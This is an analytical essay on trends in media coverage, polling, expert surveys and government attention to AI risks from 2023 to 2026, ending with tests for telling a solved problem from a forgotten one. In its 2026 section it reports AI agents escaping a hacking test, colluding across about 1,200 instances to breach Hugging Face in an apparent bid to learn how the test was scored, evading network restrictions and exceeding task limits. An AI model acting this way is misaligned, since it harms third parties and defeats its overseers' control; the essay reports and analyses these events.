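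The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted reported incidents and hazards into 14 themes and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. The themes include synthetic media (such as faked videos), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some shares increased and some declined. Others rose and fell intermittently, as one would expect when single events drive coverage.

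A declining share is easy to misread when the total is growing. Suppose a monitor records 100 incidents in one year, 18 of them involving self-driving cars, and 300 incidents a few years later, 24 of them involving self-driving cars. The cars' share has fallen from 18% to 8%, but their count has risen. When total reports triple, a theme's count falls only if its share drops below a third of its earlier level, which here is 6%.

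Before 2023, many entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies on people submitting cases, involved self-driving cars. TIME reported that entries about malicious uses of AI, such as scams, have grown eightfold since 2022, while entries about misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025. These are counts rather than shares, so growth in the total can't explain the decrease. AI systems may be discriminating less, but much discrimination goes unnoticed, and the people who submit cases may now be focusing on chatbots.

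The OECD's website describes incidents as a falling share of AI news, but in a January 2026 conference presentation the OECD (2026) called the share stable. Both could be true of different periods. Either way, reports of harm have grown no faster than AI news as a whole. However, AI news also includes product launches and stock prices, so an investment boom could lower the share while harm was increasing.

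*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives three reasons why the monthly count might rise: more media attention, more use of AI, and more harm each time someone uses it. The reporting identity can be extended to cover all three:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

If AI use triples and the share of harms that reporters cover rises by half, the number of reports rises to 4.5 times its earlier level (3 × 1.5), even though each use is as safe as before. The number of people harmed still triples, so a company and a regulator could look at the same figures and reasonably disagree about whether things have got worse. The framework therefore estimates trends in harm and exposure separately.

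Another proposal is to remove the effect of attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google Trends data in a statistical model to help determine whether a burst of reports reflects more danger or just more public interest. It demonstrates the method on harm from chatbots used for mental health support. But people also search more when a danger grows, so a model that attributes every rise in searches to public interest alone could miss a real increase in danger. A safer approach would use changes in attention unrelated to AI, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with the Olympics.

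### Different newspapers, different risks

If danger alone determined coverage, newspapers in the same country would emphasise roughly the same risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested this on 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model picked out the negative effects described in each article and sorted them by type.

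Overall, news outlets covered economic and environmental harms most often, though much less so in Israel and India. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these harms, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Americans on both sides live with the same AI systems, so the difference must come mainly from what editors and readers care about. This is evidence that coverage does not simply match the hazards, although both groups of outlets may have been describing real risks.

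The sample favours free websites. The researchers started with 178,172 links but could download only 17.5% of the articles, partly because of paywalls. Newspapers that charge their readers may differ from each other less than free sites do, or in other ways.

### American polls that repeated a question

A change in a poll figure means little unless the pollster asked the same question both times. Several American pollsters have done this for AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a series that began in 2021. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) gives the changes between two Quinnipiac University polls, so we can calculate the earlier figures. Gallup has asked about AI's effects in a survey with Bentley University and has separately asked workers about their own jobs.

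| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew: AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
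| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) |
| Gallup: workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 15% (2021) | 22% (2023) |

Almost all of the rise in Pew's first question came between December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and August 2023, when the figure went from 38% to 52%. The next two annual readings were 51% and 50%. Although the total has been flat since 2023, when older adults' views had mostly settled, concern among young adults kept rising until, in 2026, a majority of those under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited.

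Pew's series barely changed over the past year, while Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points, well beyond sampling error. Worry had fallen in Gallup's series, but that series ends in 2025, before most of Quinnipiac's rise. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the middle option that Pew and Gallup offer. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in 2026. Gallup lets them say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Someone who went from mildly hopeful to mildly worried could give Pew the same answer both times but switch sides for Quinnipiac.

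Combining different pollsters' questions into one trend would be even more misleading. In April 2026, a month after Quinnipiac's 55%, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 38% of voters thought AI hurt people's daily lives and 28% thought it made no difference. Because the questions differed, these figures are not evidence that fear of AI fell by almost a third in a month.

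If we treated two polls on using AI to choose military targets as one series, support and opposition would both have grown. In August 2025, 48% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that the government should never use AI this way, 24% would have allowed it and 28% were unsure, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In Quinnipiac's poll the following March, a slight majority opposed such use and 36% supported it.

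The increase in the share of people who expect AI to cause job losses is the best supported, because Pew and Quinnipiac each repeated a question and both figures rose. The rise began without mass unemployment, with the American jobless rate at 4.2% in July 2025. That doesn't make the expectation irrational, since Pew asked about the next twenty years. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Zucker's distinction between problems that people meet directly and those they know from the news would predict a gap like this, though people could simply have noticed that AI helps them while harming others.

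### How AI entered the top ten fears

Chapman University asks Americans every year how afraid they are of things ranging from sharks to corrupt officials. In 2026 AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). "AI harming the political process" came third and "AI hurting the economy" seventh. Popular Science reported that this was the first year the researchers asked about AI.

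Chapman University's *America’s Top Fears 2015* (2015) found that 22.2% of people were afraid of artificial intelligence and 28.9% were afraid of robots replacing the workforce. The share afraid of AI replacing people at work was 46.8% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and 49.2% in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025). The 2.4-point increase is within the margin of error, which is usually 3.5 to 4 points for one year's figure.

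The two AI fears in the 2026 top ten appear to come from new questions. The 2025 list had one question that mentioned AI, while Marketplace names five from 2026. More questions give AI more chances to reach the top ten, even if the dangers haven't grown. These two also linked AI to elections and financial collapse, and politics and the economy already frightened people.

Fear of corrupt officials also fell, from 69.1% to 61.1%, as did fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill, from 58.9% to 51.8%. Fear of AI's effect on politics ranked third in 2026 with 51.9%, a score that would have ranked 13th in 2025. Fear of its effect on the economy scored 49.7%, which would have ranked 17th in 2025, the same rank as AI at work that year. Without results for the same questions from an earlier year, nobody can tell whether these two fears grew.

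Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) reports that fear of being unemployed rose by 14.5 points in a year. This is weak evidence that AI increased the fear, because fear of not being able to pay off college debt rose by 20.9 points in the same comparison. Jumps that large suggest that the researchers changed how they asked the questions or counted the answers, for example by leaving out people who have no college debt. The comparison also leaves the 2024 score for AI at work blank, although the full list for that year includes it.

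Over a longer period, the fear of machines taking jobs probably grew. The share of people reporting it rose from 28.9% in 2015 to 49.2% in 2025, an increase too large to dismiss even though the wording changed from robots to AI. But fear of economic collapse rose almost as much, from 39.2% to 58.2%, so part of the increase may come from a general rise in fear or in people's willingness to report it.

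### Worry about losing control of AI

Polls about AI escaping human control or destroying humanity are harder to compare than polls about jobs. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of humanity. In October 2026, 33% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that the growth of AI posed a high risk of human extinction. Worry may not have fallen, because a person can think that AI could threaten humanity without considering the risk high.

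YouGov provides a better comparison, having asked Americans in both April 2023 and mid-2025 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in 2023 and 43% in 2025, so worry about extinction stayed roughly level while both the use of AI and coverage of it grew.

By autumn 2026, after several serious AI incidents and with the midterm elections close, most Americans told pollsters they were uneasy about control of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents to a September CBS News/YouGov poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government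 to keep AI under human control. Each poll measured opinion only once, so neither can show whether the incidents or the campaign had increased worry. Wanting AI under human control is also a weak sign of fear, since most people would say the same of a nuclear power station even if they considered it safe.

Comparisons within a single poll are safer. In the October poll that asked about extinction, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Each share was roughly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found the same order.

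Americans also differ by party, though the size of the difference depends on the question. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party. If views come to follow party more closely, concern could change after an election even if the technology has not.

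### What AI researchers say

One might expect AI researchers to follow AI risks more closely than the public does. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly in the long run (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
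| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Researchers' estimate of the danger stayed the same, but more of them wanted work on safety. They may have thought the field was neglecting the subject, which would be a good reason to want more work even if the risk hadn't changed. The nearer date can't explain the change between 2016 and 2022, because the date barely moved until 2023.

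The constant 5% may also hide some change, because people tend to answer questions like this in round numbers. A researcher whose estimate had risen from 4% to 6% might well write 5% both times. Wording affects experts' answers too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked a different group about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely.

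Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 replied. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but so may people who think those worries are wrong. The survey series also stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover how researchers reacted to the far more capable systems that followed.

### Other countries

The pattern in Pew's main question also appears outside the United States, where nervousness about AI jumped after the release of ChatGPT and then levelled off. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39% said yes at the end of 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024.

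Levels of worry about AI differ widely between countries. In 2023, 69% of Australians were nervous about AI, compared with 23% of Japanese, although people in both countries could use many of the same products. Differences in jobs and labour shortages could justify some of that gap, but probably not all of it. National habits of answering surveys and long-standing attitudes to machines must account for part of it. A country's level of worry is therefore a poor measure of the danger its people face. Changes over time within one country are somewhat more informative.

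There is much less evidence for poorer countries. Even *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage across several continents, drew only about 4% of its articles from Africa, and more than half of those came from Nigeria. Its sample included 38 articles from Uganda and 4,846 from the United Kingdom.

### How the 2023 prediction has fared

Fear of AI has not declined in the United States in the three and a half years since Grady and Castro's report, which expected familiarity to reduce it. Pew's main measure of concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, although the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, from 18% to 34%. Quinnipiac's figures also rose.

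Young adults fit the theory least well. They use chatbots more than older people do, so familiarity should have calmed them first, but their concern kept rising after everyone else's had levelled off. In October 2026, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. However, one poll, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to cut jobs. The next month, Pew found no such difference between young adults and people aged 30 to 64.

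Marketplace reported from the Chapman survey that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, which at first looks like support for Grady and Castro. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it. Suppose 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, and familiarity really is what calms the users. If the share of users grows from 20% to 50%, total worry should fall from 56% to 50%:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 56%

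0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%

If worry about AI stays level while more people use it, either familiarity does not reduce worry or something else is increasing it about as fast.

Something else may well have done so. A jazz record in 1930 was much like one in 1920, but AI companies have kept replacing their systems with more capable ones. Someone who became comfortable in 2023 with a chatbot that wrote birthday poems has little experience relevant to an AI agent that breaks into a government website. Familiarity might still calm people if the technology stopped changing, but the forecast was about AI as it actually developed. Where people became more worried because AI had done more harm, it was wrong to call their worry a panic.

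The drop in Gallup's figure from 40% to 31% is the best evidence for Grady and Castro's view. It came early, between 2023 and 2024, and may show that the first shock of ChatGPT wore off for some people. Fears about particular risks can also fade while overall concern stays high, and the drop in reports about misinformation and discrimination is consistent with that. A general decline could still come, but it hasn't yet, so a government that took their advice to wait for one before passing laws on generative AI would not have passed any.

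## Government and company attention to AI risks, 2023 to 2026

Pew's main measure of American concern about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but governments and AI companies took up the dangers in 2023, gave them less weight in 2025 and early 2026, and then returned to them. Laws, orders and company policies have dates, so readers can check what happened just before each change.

### The rise in 2023

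OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable chatbot model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No large laboratory is known to have done so. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

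Governments acted within months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test new models. Congress heard from 131 witnesses on AI that year, up from 18 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics.

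The closest thing to one of Downs's dramatic events behind this rise was a product that anyone could try, not an accident. A demonstration of what a system can do is weaker evidence of danger than an accident, but officials had some reason for concern, since AI researchers were also predicting that machines would outdo people sooner than they had previously expected.

### The partial retreat

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed another to remove barriers to American dominance in AI. In February France hosted a successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, called it the AI Action Summit, and gave much of it to investment. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries endorsed the closing declaration, but the United States and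 Britain refused to sign it. The British government complained that the declaration contained too little about national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about AI risks.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retreated a year after the governments did. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy did add regular public reports on the risks of the company's models.

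The usual counts of policy attention show almost no retreat. The 2023 and 2024 counts, except those of witnesses, come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The witness counts and all others come from the following year's edition, so small differences between the two sets may reflect changes in method.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
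| Federal regulations on AI | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| State laws on AI | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

The number of witnesses fell by 22% from 2023 to 2025 but was still more than five times the 2022 number. The number of federal regulations held steady, but the 2025 total includes the order that replaced Biden's and a December order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Each order adds one to the count, whether it requires model testing or opposes states that require it. Washington therefore gave AI about as much attention as before, but less of it went to the risks. Nobody seems to have counted attention to the risks separately from attention to AI in general.

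The share of witnesses from industry also rose, from 27% in the Congress of 2023–24 to 37% in 2025, while the share of academics fell from 25% to 15%. Stanford HAI links industry's growing share to companies now building most of the leading models, which makes their staff the obvious people to ask. Those staff also have the most to lose from regulation.

### What AI systems could do meanwhile

If AI had stalled in 2025, losing interest in its dangers would have been sensible, as it was in the late 1980s. The best-known measure of progress shows the opposite. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

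chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a one in three chance of completing a two-hour task. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

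METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the length of software task that a model could manage at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released that November. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. Even a full 20% cut would leave the later figure at 256 minutes. The length that the best models could manage therefore at least quadrupled in the same months that the two governments renamed their institutes and Trump's officials took apart Biden's policy.

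Risk depends on more than capability. A model that can do five hours of programming may help a bank find holes in its software as readily as it helps a thief, and the harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and whether it does what its users intend. Better safeguards could in principle have cancelled out the growth in capability. Like the count of warheads in the 1960s, the horizon measures only one ingredient of the danger, so it doesn't show that risk rose fourfold, or that it rose at all. It does rule out the most innocent explanation of the retreat, that AI had turned out weaker than people feared. The new administration argued that rules would slow American companies down, not that safeguards had improved.

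On this measure, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026, but warned that the tasks it used could not reliably measure anything longer.

### What outlasted the retreat

American states passed more AI laws in 2025 than in 2024, even as federal policy moved away from regulation. Three organisations that count these laws agree on the increase but give different totals for 2025. Stanford HAI, which includes only laws whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence", counted 150. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislation-tracking company MultiState, gives 144, up from 99 in 2024. Scott Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159. The number of bills introduced grew faster than the number of laws, from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025, so the share enacted fell from about 16% to 12%.

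A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to stop state regulation by executive order, using lawsuits and a threat to withhold broadband money. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) reports that states had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have deterred some states, but he found no clear link with party or with the amount of broadband money at stake.

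The content of the laws changed more than their number. The order had left states free to protect children and regulate data centres, and legislators turned to both. Fourteen of the new laws, passed in states led by both parties, covered companion chatbots, which had gained attention in 2025 after news reports linked one to a teenager's suicide. Over the same period, broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared. Colorado had passed the leading one in 2024, but postponed it and then cut it back sharply before it had been tried. Nothing suggests that hiring or lending software had become fairer in the meantime, so discrimination looks more like a lapse than any other subject in this retreat.

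A few states still pursued laws on the most advanced AI models. California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring developers to assess severe risks and report serious safety incidents. Illinois legislators followed in 2026 with a bill that added yearly outside audits.

The EU also continued to phase in its AI Act, though more slowly. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models from that August, both during the supposed retreat. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Lawmakers had prepared the delay during the quieter period, but it became law on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the biggest AI incident yet became news. The date of the law therefore doesn't show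 when European attention was lowest.

The two renamed institutes continued to test models. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept submitting their models to the American institute after it was renamed. Peters and Hogwood would have classified both changes as successions, not terminations. When the White House wanted advanced models tested in 2026, it already had staff who knew how to test them.

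### The return in 2026

Federal attention returned before any public incident. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of an executive order would have required companies to submit such models for testing. The next draft made submission voluntary and gave the government 90 days for its review. Trump called off the signing in May, hours before it was due, saying he did not want to weaken the American position against China.

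In the executive order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked for up to 30 days to review new AI models and ruled out any compulsory licence. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reported that many AI companies had preferred the shorter review, and that the largest had worked on the order with the White House. Still, National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct response to what advanced models might do to national security.

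Five weeks later, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a hacking test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's apparent aim was to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Like the StarLink contamination, those breaches happened while hardly anyone was looking for them.

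Then companies did what the letter of 2023 had asked for, briefly:

- In August OpenAI said that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until the 28th.
- Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier training for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models. One of its agents had got past network restrictions during training on the 20th, though the Associated Press tied the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.
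- It also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

A pause costs a company money, so it is better evidence of attention than a signature. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies decided for themselves when the danger had passed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful public model, on 3 September, between two of the pauses.

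On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate how fast they went, and he asked governments to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Trump called the warnings a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the industry could regulate itself and that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks after the hoax remark, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

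Congress passed no AI safety legislation before the November 2026 elections. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Republican Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass a short bill requiring companies to keep a way to shut their AI systems off. He thought any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

### Safety or electricity bills

There is strong evidence that real events raised attention at companies and the White House in 2026. The June order followed Mythos, and the pauses followed break-ins that METR and other outsiders examined. In October, leading House Democrats asked five companies to report any safety incident within 48 hours of finding it. Even opponents of heavy regulation took the July intrusion seriously. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomed the likelihood of vetoes, pointed out that current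 law might leave nobody liable for harm done by a company's internal agents, and suggested changing the law.

The case is weaker for voters. They gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, the huge buildings full of computers on which AI runs, crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In some accounts, the question covered AI and data centres together. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of runaway AI agents could have given the same answer. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) also reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

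The timing also favours electricity as the explanation. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms Over 2026* (2025) described power bills as a key issue in that autumn's elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia, eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that, in late September 2026, the only measure Congress had a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with electricity costs.

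An August 2026 survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written for The Conversation by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of power and water, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The survey may understate that distrust, because people tend to give a pollster the nearest concrete reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that the voters who opposed data centres were those who expected AI to do more harm than good. Some campaigners say that the buildings symbolise a fear of losing work, but no exit poll separated that fear from other concerns.

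Data centres may not have changed many votes either. The same researchers found that opponents of data centres leaned Democratic even after allowing for party and ideology, but a single survey can't show which view came first. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a data centre near them and voted Republican anyway. But voters limited data centres in 40 of the 41 places where that question was on the ballot by itself, which is much clearer evidence of what they wanted.

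This is roughly what Zucker's distinction predicts. People experience data centres and power bills directly, but they learn of a break-in by AI agents only from the news. The two subjects then merged in politics. A candidate who won on electricity prices arrives in Washington with a mandate on "AI", which also helps the safety bills.

### What explains each turn

Five explanations are common. None fits all three turns.

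| | Rise, 2023 | Retreat, 2025 | Return, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor until November |
| Competition with China | Poor fit | Partial | Worked against it |
| Industry lobbying | Poor fit | Partial | Worked against it |
| Incidents | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Insiders' warnings | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial |

The 2024 election best explains the American retreat, because Republicans had promised in their platform that July to repeal Biden's order. It can't explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge; the obvious reason for that is competition between companies.

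The effects of rivalry with China and of lobbying are harder to judge, since both were present throughout. American officials already saw China as a rival in 2023, when both countries signed the Bletchley declaration. Altman asked the Senate that year to require licenses for powerful models, and in 2025 the companies that wanted Congress to override state laws lost by 99 to 1. Rivalry and lobbying probably affected how strict a policy would be more than whether the subject came up. For example, Mythos put the June order on the agenda, but between the first draft and the last, the order went from compulsory to voluntary and from 90 days to 30.

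Insiders also kept issuing warnings during the retreat. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026), but federal policy did not change. Novelty helped such warnings gain attention in 2023, and events involving Hugging Face helped in 2026. Three shifts in attention are too few to test five explanations properly, and several of the causes overlapped, but the return of attention followed events in the technology more closely than the retreat did.

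### The next Congress

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Their committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold and can compel executives to testify, so the number of witnesses on AI will almost certainly rise. It would rise even if AI became safer over the winter, because the voters who elected the new majorities were thinking mostly about other issues. The number of hearings in 2027 will therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous AI is.

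Legislators have many bills ready. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals for independent audits, mandatory incident reports, shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. One new campaign group, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants all work on the most advanced models to stop.

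Any of these bills would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats also disagree about what to pass and which committee should handle it. In early December much of the attention went to a security scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over possible Chinese access to its products. The scandal gave the bills more urgency, according to AP, although it had nothing to do with whether AI systems obey their developers.

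The National Law Review (2026) forecasts that a comprehensive American law may stay out of reach without a major AI incident. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could win enough votes to overcome the president's opposition (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). If both are right, the timing of a law will depend on when something goes visibly wrong, and Congress could take much longer to address a danger that grew without an accident.

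## Evidence that separates a solved problem from a forgotten one

If Congress acts on AI only after something goes visibly wrong, a quiet year may persuade people that the danger has passed. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how little a quiet year should count. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has solved a problem. Attention would very likely fall after a solution (90%), but it would probably fall without one too (70%), because another story would take over or people would get bored. Once attention has fallen, the chance that the problem is solved becomes

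(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24%

The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that a constant-effort measure of the harm falls as well. If that would happen 90% of the time after a solution and 10% of the time without one, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 74%

These inputs are illustrative, and other choices would be reasonable. Nearly all of the increase in the chance of a solution comes from the fall in the measure, which would have raised it to 69% even without a fall in attention. But this assumes that people keep counting carefully after they lose interest. If they don't, the figures might fall 60% of the time even when nobody has solved anything, and the chance of a solution would be only 33%.

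### Six tests

Several other kinds of evidence can also distinguish a solution from a lapse, and all of them can mislead.

The most useful indicator is one measured with constant effort, because a decline in it can't be the result of people no longer looking. Such an indicator can still measure the wrong thing. For example, governments could count warheads accurately for decades without learning how likely a war was. An indicator can also fall because fewer people are exposed to the danger, as when a hurricane keeps swimmers at home and shark bites drop.

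It also helps to know how a remedy works. Chemists knew how chlorine destroys ozone, so they could predict that the ozone layer would recover slowly after factories stopped making CFCs. Without a known mechanism, an improvement that follows a remedy may be a coincidence. However, people can easily think of a mechanism afterwards, and a real one may be too weak to explain the whole improvement. The evidence is more convincing if someone predicted how much the harm would fall, and when.

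Places that did less about a hazard may show what would have happened without the remedy. This comparison fails if the remedy reached them anyway, as Y2K software fixes did before 2000, or if they did less because they faced less risk.

The hardest test of a solution is whether the gain lasts after people stop working to maintain it. Smallpox did not return after countries stopped vaccinating, while malaria came back to Sri Lanka after spraying ended. The test can mislead when the effects of stopping are delayed. New York's tuberculosis cases, for example, kept falling for years after the first programme cuts. A programme that fails the test may still be worth its cost, because it controls the hazard even though it hasn't removed it.

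When criteria for success are set in advance and outsiders judge whether a programme has met them, its managers cannot declare success based on whatever happened to improve. The World Health Organization's rule of two years without a smallpox case worked this way. But the standard outsiders apply can still be too narrow. For example, a panel that asked only whether one laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic might have declared all gene splicing safe.

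Monitoring should continue after people have declared the problem solved. Scientists detected the illegal production of CFC-11 because they had never stopped sampling the air. But monitoring can give false comfort if no instrument measures the place where the harm occurs. It also achieves little if nobody acts on the results, as in New York, which kept counting tuberculosis patients throughout its epidemic.

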